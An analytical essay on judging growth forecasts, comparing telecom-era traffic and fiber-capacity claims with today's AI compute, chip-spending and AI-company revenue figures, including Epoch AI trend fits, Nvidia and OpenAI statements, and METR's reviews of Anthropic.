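The lower rate could also mislead, because it covers less than three years. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the latest quarter Epoch AI used, which ended in July. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would mean 16-fold growth over a year if that pace held. By choosing a short enough window, a forecaster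 could find support for either a slowdown or very rapid growth in the same industry and year.

### Is the current trend a spurt?

Forecasters who extrapolate training compute can reply that they use more than two unusual years of data. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, based on more than 300 models from fourteen years. It also tried more complicated curves, including a line with a bend and one with a sudden jump, but none was clearly better than steady exponential growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same rate, but probably from the same database, so it is not independent confirmation.

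The growth also came from more than one company. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about sevenfold a year at Meta, over periods of seven to twelve years. These rates are uncertain, and the interval for OpenAI runs from threefold to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of growth at the frontier is nearly the same whether it counts the top model at each date or the top twenty.

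This is a good answer to the objection that today's growth rate is another two-year spurt. UUNET's figure described one company, and there was no evidence that Internet traffic grew at close to that rate outside 1995 and 1996. But the length of a trend does not guarantee that it will continue. The carriers of 1990 had seen decades of slow growth in voice traffic, and their forecasts still failed. The most recent data are also too sparse to settle much on their own. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

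The measured growth rate can still be nearly as high as OpenAI's, depending on which models are counted. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI thinks this was because language models started small and then caught up with the largest models of other kinds. That happened around mid-2020, and growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to about fivefold a year. Someone who took 9.5-fold as the normal rate would predict about 77,000-fold growth over five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at the later rate.

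### Testing a rate by refitting it

A forecaster can check for these errors by refitting the trend over different windows and without the most extreme points, then reporting the range of results. Epoch AI published enough alternative fits to do this for frontier models. The table gives the most recent yearly growth factor under each fit to data from 2010 to May 2024. The two extreme points are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

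| Shape of the fitted line | With both AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Straight throughout | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Bends in 2018 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Jumps and bends in 2018 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The straight line fits worse than the others, with or without the AlphaGo models. That leaves a range of 3.3 to 4.8 times a year, which compounds over five years to about 400-fold growth at the low end and 2,600-fold at the high end. A forecaster should therefore state the range as total growth over the period, because annual rates make the uncertainty look small. The range is still narrow compared with the gap between the 100-day claim and the actual growth of traffic.

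Averaging over one longer window does not remove the effect of the spurt. From December 1990 to December 2001, Internet traffic grew by an average factor of 2.6 to 2.8 a year, but outside the spurt the factor was about 2. A planner who compared several windows in 1998 would have noticed that the high rates all depended on the same two years.

OpenAI's data from 2018 show what the test can miss. OpenAI published calculations for eleven of its fifteen results, and a twelfth estimate, for AlphaGo Zero, can be calculated from its 300,000-fold ratio. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these twelve estimates, dated by first publication, gives growth of about 13-fold a year. Without DQN and AlphaGo Zero, the rate falls to about 7.5-fold. Over nine years, that lowers the forecast from about 9 billion-fold to about 70 million-fold, a factor of more than 100.

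Even the lower rate was far too high, because the remaining ten results all came from the same few years of rapid catching up. Only the data from before 2012, which showed a two-year doubling, or growth of just 1.4-fold a year, would have lowered the range enough. A range of 1.4-fold to 13-fold a year would have been too wide for planning a data center, but it would have included the growth that followed.

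## Figures from interested parties, and how they are repeated

Forecasters make a mistake when they rely on a seller's figure without an independent check, or use it for a quantity it did not describe, even if the seller is honest. O'Dell's figure of a doubling every four months roughly matched the maps of UUNET's own network, and it misled people only when they applied it to traffic on the whole Internet. Interested sources can also be right. Telstra and Genuity both sold network services, and their figures are some of the best evidence that traffic doubled each year. A forecaster who rejected every company's figures would have had almost no data in 1998, and would have little more today.

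Three questions help to decide how far to trust a figure:

- Who gains if people believe it?
- What quantity does it measure?
- Who else could measure it?

The growth rate in Inktomi's white paper does badly on all of these questions. Inktomi sold software that customers would need more if traffic grew fast, the rate may have described one carrier's capacity, and the engineers at other carriers who could have contradicted it mostly kept quiet. A reader can't use the answers to prove a figure true or false, but can use them to decide what to check.

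### Nvidia's $3 trillion to $4 trillion

Nvidia's best-known forecast of AI spending comes from its earnings call on August 27, 2025. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said the company expected spending on AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said on the same call that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives about $35 billion. If that share held, Nvidia would receive roughly $1.8 trillion to $2.8 trillion of the forecast spending.

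It is harder to tell whether the forecast is a total for the rest of the decade or an annual figure. In August, Huang treated it as a total, saying that the four largest cloud companies were already spending $600 billion a year, which would come to $3 trillion over the five years left in the decade even without growth. The next day, CoStar News' *Nvidia expects global AI infrastructure spending to approach $4 trillion* (2025) also reported it as a total. But twelve weeks later, in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress spoke of "$3 trillion to $4 trillion in annual AI infrastructure build" by the end of the decade.

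A five-year total of $3 trillion to $4 trillion averages $600 billion to $800 billion a year. If that amount is instead annual spending by 2030, spending would have to grow 38 to 46 percent a year from $600 billion in 2025, and the five years together would cost about $9 trillion to $11 trillion. Either Nvidia had nearly tripled its forecast or one of the two descriptions was imprecise, and Kress's prepared remarks did not mention any change. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported "trillions of dollars in industry-wide spending", which fits both versions, so readers could not have noticed a change from it.

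The $600 billion starting point has similar problems. In August, Kress gave it as the year's data center spending by companies "from the cloud to enterprises", while Huang attributed all of it to four companies. *Jensen Huang Just Delivered Incredible News for Nvidia Stock Investors*, an article reposted by the trading platform Webull, added up those companies' own figures and got a little over $350 billion. By November, Kress was saying that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $600 billion in 2026, so Huang's number for 2025 was about a year early. CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO sees ‘significant growth opportunities ahead’ despite China-related hurdles* described the $600 billion as capital expenditure on "AI data centers", but capital expenditure also pays for other things, including Amazon's warehouses.

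Outsiders can check this spending after the fact because the big cloud companies publish audited accounts, but they can't check plans this way. In *Circular Financing*, the investor Tunguz (2025) compared Nvidia with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent its customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s. He put Lucent's lending commitments at $8.1 billion, or 24 percent of its yearly revenue, and Nvidia's investments in its customers at $110 billion, or 67 percent. But $100 billion of that was a planned investment in OpenAI, and two months after Nvidia announced the plan, Kress said the companies were still "working toward a definitive agreement". Without that investment, Nvidia's share falls to about 6 percent, which is about a quarter of Lucent's instead of nearly three times as much.

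Tunguz's worry about suppliers that finance their customers is still reasonable. An order is usually good evidence that a customer wants the product, but weaker evidence if the supplier provided the money.

Kress also said in November that the Nvidia chips already installed were "fully utilized". She probably meant that customers had rented or assigned all of them. She cannot have meant that they ran at their peak speed, since even large training runs stay well below it. Nvidia hears from its customers whether the chips are in use, but the cloud companies have the actual records.

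### Forecasts that were too low

Nvidia's short-term forecasts have often been too low, though the August 2025 call included one that was too low and one that was far too high. Kress predicted revenue of $54 billion for the next quarter, give or take 2 percent, and Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, above that range. She also said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips, a model made for China, if political obstacles cleared. Sales came to about $50 million, so her figure was 40 to 100 times too high. Kress blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

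She had kept the H20 sales out of the revenue forecast. Companies have good reason to be cautious in such forecasts, because investors check them within three months and tend to punish a miss, so executives gain by aiming slightly low. Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 until 2030, and until then a high number helps to sell chips. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on when the company expects someone to check.

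Outside analysts, who don't sell chips, also guessed too low. According to Kress, during 2025 they raised their forecast of the largest cloud companies' 2026 spending by more than $200 billion, to about $600 billion. A forecaster who distrusted Nvidia at the start of 2025 and used the analysts' average instead would have been at least a third below their November forecast. Distrust of a seller is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not by itself justify a lower forecast. Similarly, in 1990 the telephone carriers had grown wary of predictions of rapid growth just before it arrived.

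### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI usually describes its computing power in gigawatts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls this 9.5-fold growth in "compute". She compares it with annualized revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, and argues that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She also writes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute.

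Gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing capacity probably grew by more than a factor of 9.5. Nvidia claims that its GB300 systems produce ten times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation. That is also a seller's figure, and it probably comes from a task that suits the new chips, but even a much smaller gain would matter over two years. Estimating growth in FLOP from Friar's gigawatts would therefore give too low a rate, whereas O'Dell's route-miles could overstate growth in traffic.

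The claim that compute drives revenue is less certain than the figures themselves. Friar has three years of data, in which compute and revenue each roughly tripled twice. More compute could have brought in more customers, as she argues, but higher revenue also pays for more compute, as she says in the same article, and the data cannot separate the two effects. OpenAI was raising very large sums to buy computing capacity at the time, so it stood to gain if investors accepted her explanation.

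Her figures are still useful for checking other people's claims. On the August call, Kress said that $3 million spent on Nvidia's equipment "can generate $30 million in token revenue". At Huang's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost about $95 billion to build, and revenue of $20 billion a year would take nearly five years to match that. The comparison is unfair to Nvidia in some respects, because OpenAI uses much of its compute for research and free users, and some of its equipment was older and cheaper. Kress also said only what the equipment could earn. Even so, an investor who took the tenfold return as typical would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's revenue.

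The larger gigawatt figures refer to plans. In January 2025 OpenAI committed to "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A company can secure capacity by signing a contract years before any chips are running. The commitment is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had available in 2025. Nvidia's planned partnership with OpenAI was also for at least 10 gigawatts, and adding the two figures might count some of the same data centers twice.

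### Google's tokens

Google publishes a different measure, the number of tokens it processes each month. At its developer conference in May 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the total was more than 480 trillion across its products and developer services, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The total therefore grew almost 50-fold in a year, doubling about every 65 days, faster than even the 100-day claim.

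There is no particular reason to doubt the count, but it is a poor guide to growth in compute. A small model needs far fewer FLOP to process a token than a large one, and Google did not say how the tokens were divided between its models. The total can also rise when Google adds AI to an existing product, or when a model starts to write out long reasoning before it answers. Google gains if investors and developers see its AI growing quickly, and nobody outside the company can repeat the count. A forecaster could reasonably conclude little more than that Google's models were processing far more text than a year before.

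### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion on October 8. Mills's outlet, Axios, had also published the higher figure, which came from OpenAI. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, cites a person familiar with the matter who said OpenAI first told investors the rate was approaching $70 billion, and later that it was almost $50 billion.

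Both figures describe the same month's business. If a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain sales through partners. Investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI's was adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure became misleading when it circulated without an explanation of the adjustment.

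Adjusting the figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion also made the company look smaller than Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had passed $65 billion in July, according to Reuters. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. AI stocks fell on the correction, as Wheatley reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026).

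Reporters had enough information in September to doubt the $70 billion figure. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) had appeared in mid-August, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) still put OpenAI at just over $40 billion on September 3. Reaching $70 billion would have meant growing 75 percent in about a month, which would take more than five months at OpenAI's 2025 growth rate. Axios went on to repeat the $70 billion figure even though its September 3 article had explained the most likely reason for it, the difference between the two accounting methods.

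The size of the adjustment is also odd. Reuters found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and that those sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Leaving out the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, and a source told Axios it would be 6 to 10 percent. Adjusting for the same difference in method raised OpenAI's revenue by 40 percent. That is possible if OpenAI keeps only a small part of what customers pay its partners, but neither Mills nor Reuters breaks down the $20 billion.

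Even the corrected figure is annualized revenue, which usually means one month's revenue multiplied by 12, rather than what OpenAI took in over a year. The Daily Upside's *As costs mount OpenAI touts early advertising win* gives actual revenue for 2025 as $13.1 billion, compared with the $20 billion in Friar's article.

| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $13.1 billion | All of 2025 | Revenue over the year |
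| More than $20 billion | 2025 | Annualized |
| $6.7 billion | Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue over three months |
| About $50 billion | September 2026 | Annualized, with OpenAI's share of partner sales |
| About $70 billion | September 2026 | Annualized, with partner sales adjusted to Anthropic's method |

The two figures for 2025 are consistent. If annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $6 billion to $20 billion over a year, the company takes in about $11.6 billion during that year, a little less than the $13.1 billion OpenAI reportedly took in. An annualized figure fairly describes a fast-growing company at one moment, but comparing it with another company's yearly total or with a full-year cost is misleading.

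### A growth rate of "44x"

People can repeat a figure carelessly even when they have nothing to sell. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), published on a technology news site in May 2026, stated that frontier training compute had grown "approximately 44 times per year" since 2023 and attributed the number to Epoch AI. Epoch AI gives growth of about five times a year since 2020, and its estimate for notable models of all kinds since 2010 was 4.4 times a year. Someone most likely dropped the decimal point in 4.4, but nothing on the site confirms this.

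The article gives the number two meanings. In one place, compute grows 44-fold a year, and in another it grows "44 times faster annually than the pre-2023 baseline", which the site puts at 3.8-fold a year. The article calls the difference a "structural break" and advises investors to reconsider their infrastructure plans. It also says there was no working link to the source.

A reader could have caught the mistake by multiplying out the growth rate. Growth of 44 times a year compounds to about 85,000 times in three years. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a frontier model in the spring of 2026 would have needed about 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP. That is about 3,600 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

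The same article reports that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Epoch AI had already listed 33 such models in mid-2025. The site warned that a change in how Epoch AI counted models might explain part of the jump, but still told companies that their legal obligations had expanded.

Later that month the site used the number again. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Epoch AI Data Points, One Investment Thesis* (2026) reports growth of about four times a year and calls this "consistent with prior Epoch tracking showing 44x annual compute growth" over a longer period. The two rates differ by a factor of eleven. By then the site was citing its own earlier coverage as background, and a table in the article calls the 44x figure an anchor for the case that chip demand will grow. The CIBC report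 of 2001 had a similar contradiction between its title page and its exhibits, though CIBC was a bank with many clients in the industry and Tech Jack Solutions is an obscure website. The site's error matters mainly because it shows how a wrong number can gain authority. Readers who saw Epoch AI's name beside the figure had less reason to question it, just as the Commerce Department's name had made the 100-day claim more credible.

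### What outsiders can check

Investors in AI have better evidence than investors in telecommunications had, partly because the largest buyers of AI chips are profitable public companies with audited accounts. But audits do not rule out fraud. Lucent's accounts were audited too, and according to Tunguz, US regulators charged it with manipulating $1.148 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year. He found no sign of manipulation at Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to publish audited accounts when they go public, which should settle arguments like the one over the $70 billion.

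Data centers are also easier to observe than traffic inside a carrier's network. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and permits often list the generators and the power supply. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate how much computing a site could hold, without asking its owner. Epoch AI puts the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, how busy they are or which company is renting them. Estimators still depend on company announcements, leaks and news reports for those details.

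This dependence can make two sources look more independent than they are. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 3.2-fold a year, from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, and projected that it would pass $20 billion by the end of the year. Friar's article later gave "$20B+". Epoch AI's extrapolation was good, but its agreement with Friar's figure does not confirm the revenue itself, because both series come from figures that OpenAI released or that leaked from it. If OpenAI had counted its sales differently all along, both would have been off by the same proportion.

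A few outsiders do see the private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviews Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

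An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid criticizing it, so these published disagreements count in METR's favor.

METR is more limited in what it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, but readers cannot check it without seeing what was removed. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

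Companies do not always redact so heavily. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Like Larry Roberts's 2001 traffic study, the November assessment used private data that its readers could not examine. But Roberts worked for a company that was developing routers for the carriers he studied, while METR does not sell AI models or chips. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR saw all the evidence, but much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what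 it meant.

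## Mistaking capacity for demand

In a November 2000 email that reached the NANOG list, Mike O'Dell wrote that UUNET's network capacity, in route-miles, was doubling about every four months while its traffic was doubling every year. He had given the same capacity figure at Stanford in May. At those rates, capacity grew about eightfold a year and traffic twofold, so anyone who mistook the capacity figure for traffic would have overestimated growth by a factor of about four each year.

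O'Dell considered the gap necessary. If one mile of fiber joins two cities, he wrote, an extra gigabit of traffic needs one extra gigabit-mile of capacity. But in a real network any computer may send data to any other, and the popular destinations change from moment to moment, so the owner needs spare capacity on many long routes at once.

A simple identity shows how far this argument can go:

capacity in gigabit-miles = traffic × average distance ÷ utilization.

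If capacity grows eightfold in a year while traffic doubles, then the average distance has quadrupled, utilization has fallen by three quarters, or both have changed by smaller amounts. Neither change can continue for long. Distances stop growing once a network spans the continent and the oceans, and utilization that starts at 40 percent would be 10 percent after one year and 2.5 percent after two. O'Dell had a good reason for keeping capacity well above traffic, but not for widening the gap fourfold every year.

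The maps O'Dell showed at Stanford also imply slower growth than he claimed there. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* adds a figure of 5,281 OC12-miles for mid-1997, so the network grew about sevenfold in the following year, as it did from 1998 to 1999. O'Dell told the audience that the network had grown a millionfold in six years, or tenfold a year. At that rate it would have had about 5 OC12-miles in mid-1994, equal to some 2,000 miles of the slow T1 lines that businesses leased, which is not enough to cross the country once.

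Odlyzko ran a similar check on eightfold annual growth but made a calculation error. He started from a UUNET slogan that implied 250,000 OC12-miles at the end of 2000, and worked back to an eighth of a mile at the end of 1994. The correct result is about one mile, which is just as absurd. The starting figure is a bigger problem because it is lower than the 268,794 OC12-miles on O'Dell's slide for mid-1999, so either the slogan was out of date or the network had stopped growing.

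O'Dell assumed that the network would have to grow by a factor of one million to ten million over the next five years. Traffic that doubles every year grows 32-fold in that time. He told the audience that his job was to have the capacity ready, and that "it's the job of the sales people to make sure we need it".

### Why measures of capacity disagree

Fiber-miles measure all installed fiber, while circuit-miles, such as UUNET's, include only links that are switched on. Potential capacity is what a cable could carry if its owner lit every fiber with as many wavelengths as possible at the highest speed, as Mauldin (2017) of TeleGeography explains for undersea cables.

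A hypothetical carrier has one long cable of 100 fibers. It has lit ten of them with the best equipment on sale, which puts eight channels of 2.5 gigabits per second on each fiber. The table shows how each measure changes after three events that don't affect traffic.

| Event | Fiber-miles | Circuit-miles | Potential capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier lays a second, identical cable and leaves it dark | doubles | unchanged | doubles |
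| The carrier lights ten more fibers | unchanged | doubles | unchanged |
| A manufacturer starts selling equipment for 80 channels of 10 gigabits, and the carrier buys none | unchanged | unchanged | grows 40-fold |

Potential capacity can therefore rise sharply without anyone laying fiber or installing equipment. Odlyzko's estimated 500-fold rise over the four years to the end of 2001 was in potential capacity, which grew about 370 percent a year, while fiber-miles grew only 50 percent a year. Fiber could also grow far more slowly than traffic. In 1995, during the Internet's two-year spurt, long-distance carriers increased their installed fiber by only about 8 percent, according to an FCC study.

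Odlyzko's breakdown of the network shows why demand grew only about fourfold over the same four years. At the end of 1997, voice calls and private lines each took up 45 percent of long-distance bandwidth and the Internet 10 percent. Voice was growing 10 percent a year, private lines 40 percent and the Internet 100 percent. At those rates, 100 units of bandwidth grow to 399 after four years, with 66 for voice, 173 for private lines and 160 for the Internet.

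In Odlyzko's view, the industry was wrong both to assume an astronomical growth rate for the Internet and to apply that rate to the entire network. The 500-fold increase would not have been excessive if the Internet had grown that fast. The Internet made up a tenth of the network, and tenfold yearly growth in that part alone would have raised total demand about a thousandfold.

### Does new capacity soon fill?

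Many investors expected users to fill all the capacity that carriers built. Dreazen quotes Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, who in 1998 compared bandwidth to an attic and wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Two academic networks published enough data to test that expectation.

Britain's JANET network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, but traffic rose only modestly, according to daily volumes in Coffman and Odlyzko. The link carried an average of 270 gigabytes a day toward Britain on four ordinary working days before the upgrade and 316 on eight working days afterwards, an increase of 17 percent. The busiest day after the upgrade was 27 percent above the earlier average. Weekend traffic rose by less than 5 percent, which suggests that the old link had held users back mainly at busy hours. However, the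 figures end twelve days after the upgrade, and people may need longer to find new uses for a faster link.

Between May 1996 and February 2001, the capacity of the transatlantic link used by SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew 165 percent a year and its traffic grew 88 percent a year, according to Odlyzko. Over those nearly five years, capacity grew about 100-fold and traffic about 20-fold, so utilization fell to about a fifth of its starting level.

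SWITCH also had a case that should have favored Grubman's view. By late 1998 its link was so congested that it was losing many packets, and in December the network tripled the capacity from 8 to 24 megabits per second. Traffic briefly grew faster, then returned to its usual pace. In 2000 SWITCH raised capacity from 64 to 155 megabits per second and then to 310, again with no major change in traffic growth.

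Odlyzko did think that more capacity encouraged new uses, which led to pressure for still more capacity. He also expected links to fill up if their owners never upgraded them. But people took time to adopt new uses, so traffic could not keep up when an owner bought capacity as fast as prices allowed.

### When low utilization makes sense

A network owner has to build for the busiest moments. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports that planners usually want to add capacity when peak use reaches 70 percent. Laser Focus World reports that Internet traffic peaks at three to four times its normal level, and that each transmission speed is four times the one below it, so an owner who needs slightly more than one speed provides must buy the next.

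These habits alone can produce very low average utilization. Suppose a link's traffic doubles every year and peaks at four times the average. When the peak reaches 70 percent of capacity, average utilization is 17.5 percent. The owner then moves to a link four times as fast, and average utilization falls to 4.4 percent and takes two years to climb back to 17.5 percent. Over the full cycle, utilization averages about 9 percent, even though the owner has planned well. Merrill Lynch, an investment bank that studied US networks, put the historical average at 15 percent.

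Leaving fiber unused, or dark, can be sensible. Most of the cost of a new route goes into rights of way and digging, so a carrier saves money by putting up to 432 strands in the cable and leaving most of them dark until it needs them. According to *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001), Qwest, which had a great deal of unused fiber, told regulators that lighting fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it. Qwest objected to the word "glut" because, it argued, nobody would spend that money without customers.

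This reasoning works for one company at a time. About 40 companies had Internet backbones, many between the same cities. Each could sensibly leave room for its own traffic to grow tenfold, but they could not all win the same customers.

Fiber makers overstated the argument about peaks. In 2002 the manufacturer OFS Fitel took Merrill Lynch's average utilization of 10.7 percent, multiplied it by a peak-to-average ratio of 10, and announced that peak demand would exceed capacity by the winter. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was closer to 5 or 6, which would put peak utilization at 54 to 64 percent. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment makers, warned that some people would pick up the phone and hear no dial tone. In February 2003 Laser Focus World still described the long-haul network as badly overbuilt.

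### Where the 2.7 percent came from

TeleGeography's 2.7 percent was probably a share of potential capacity, not of installed fiber as Dreazen reported. According to a TeleGeography text that a forum user copied into MyBroadband's *How far behind are we?*, carriers had lit only 3 percent of the maximum possible bandwidth between cities in Europe and the United States. In New York, the text's example, the cables of 32 carriers could have carried 818.2 terabits per second, but only 22.6, or 2.8 percent, was lit. Potential capacity includes every unused channel on a working fiber, and it grows when manufacturers improve their equipment, which lowers the lit share.

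Estimates of the share of strands that carriers had lit were much higher. A 2001 study by the consulting firm TeleChoice, reported by Channel Futures (2001), found that carriers had lit an average of about 150 of 690 fibers on 22 major routes. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* puts the share at 25 percent for US backbone networks. In March 2001, Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers used 3 percent of their capacity on average, a figure that is easy to confuse with TeleGeography's. Hardy reports that people often mistook the Merrill Lynch figure for the share of fiber that was lit, which the same study put at 35 percent.

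| Estimate | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| TeleGeography, in MyBroadband | 3% | Potential bandwidth between cities |
| Merrill Lynch, in Hardy | 3% | Capacity, by average use |
| RHK, in Laser Focus World | 5–15% | Equipped Internet backbone capacity, by traffic |
| TeleChoice, in Channel Futures | 22% | Fibers on 22 major routes |
| TIA, in Lightwave | 25% | Fibers in US backbones |
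| Merrill Lynch, in Hardy | 35% | Carriers' fibers |

The numbers are roughly consistent. If carriers had lit a quarter of their fibers and used a tenth of the possible channels on each, they would have lit 2.5 percent of potential capacity. TeleGeography's later estimate, that only a tenth of fibers were lit, gives a lower figure.

All of these estimates are compatible with a severe glut in long-haul capacity. But a reader who learns that 97 percent of the fiber was idle will imagine a much simpler kind of waste than actually occurred, and expect the glut to last until traffic has grown 37-fold.

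### Global Crossing's good forecast

Global Crossing laid the first transatlantic cable not owned by a consortium of established telephone companies. It planned to sell capacity to newcomers that those companies would otherwise have overcharged. Lawyers consulted Odlyzko in litigation after the crash, and he learned that Global Crossing's business plan assumed demand would roughly double each year. This assumption was about right, and far below the tenfold growth the rest of the industry was talking about.

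The plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. The rivals got all three, and many built cables because they believed the 100-day claim. According to Light Reading's *Transatlantic Bandwidth*, TeleGeography estimated that only 11.6 percent of transatlantic cable capacity was in use, while cables already planned would quadruple potential capacity within four years.

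Mark (2002) reported in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* that bandwidth prices between major cities in the United States and Europe fell by about 70 percent a year for three years. If a company's sales volume doubles each year while its price falls by 70 percent, its revenue shrinks by 40 percent a year. After three years, it earns about a fifth of its original revenue, even though its volume has grown eightfold as planned.

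Knowledge at Wharton quotes a different explanation from Gerald Faulhaber, a management professor, who said that "everyone overestimated the demand for these networks". Odlyzko saw Global Crossing's assumptions and his account is more specific, but it does not fully excuse the company, which also expanded into networks on land, where the glut was worse, and later faced investigations of its accounting. Its undersea plan still shows that a builder needs to forecast its competitors' capacity as well as demand.

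### Announced, powered and used compute

AI companies can count capacity in at least as many ways as carriers could. Announced capacity is what a company plans to build. Meta, for example, intends to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds more over time, according to Fierce Network's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell excess compute capacity*. Powered capacity is the chips that are installed and have electricity. Used capacity can mean either the chips assigned to a job or the computing they actually do.

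Suppose a company has announced 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and powered 2. It has assigned 90 percent of the powered chips to some task, and those chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. The company is getting as much computing as 0.72 gigawatts of chips would deliver at peak speed, or about 7 percent of what it announced. A journalist could accurately report its utilization as 7, 40 or 90 percent.

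Even a full data center may be weak evidence of customer demand. Users ask for the work a company does to serve them, and often pay for it. Training a model is an investment, and the company's own managers decide how much to spend on it. Suppose users need 80 of a company's 100 units of compute at the busiest hour and 40 on average. If the company fills the rest with training and experiments that it can pause, its chips are busy all day, but users account for only 40 percent of the work.

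A company that owns AI chips can nearly always find something to train on them, whereas network owners had much less work that could wait for idle capacity. A busy AI chip is therefore weaker evidence of customer demand than a busy transatlantic link was, and low utilization is harder to excuse for AI chips.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Companies have paid a great deal for computing that is ready to use. *当Meta开始卖算力*, a July 2026 Chinese commentary by 研外之意, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all the available computing at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center for $1.25 billion a month until 2029. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for clusters at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 200,000 Nvidia chips. If Anthropic is renting 200,000 of them, it pays about $8.60 per chip per hour.

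The commentary gives the lowest price of a B300, a recent Nvidia chip, as about $7.40 an hour on demand, or $4.30 if the provider may interrupt the work. A customer renting in bulk for three years would normally expect a discount. Anthropic would be paying the on-demand price if the contract covered about 231,000 chips, and more if it covered fewer. This suggests that large clusters in one place were scarce even though single chips were easy to rent, although the contract price may also cover networking and other services.

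The same commentary argues that rental prices are falling, but one month's prices cannot show a trend. It also states, without giving a source, that a training cluster's utilization is 100 percent during a run and 30 to 50 percent afterwards. It treats this drop as inevitable, but a company can avoid much of it by starting the next run or more experiments.

The main evidence of a surplus comes from Meta. *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute* (Griffin and Wagner, Bloomberg, July 1, 2026) reported that the company was planning a business to sell outsiders access to computing power and models. About a week later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that it was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

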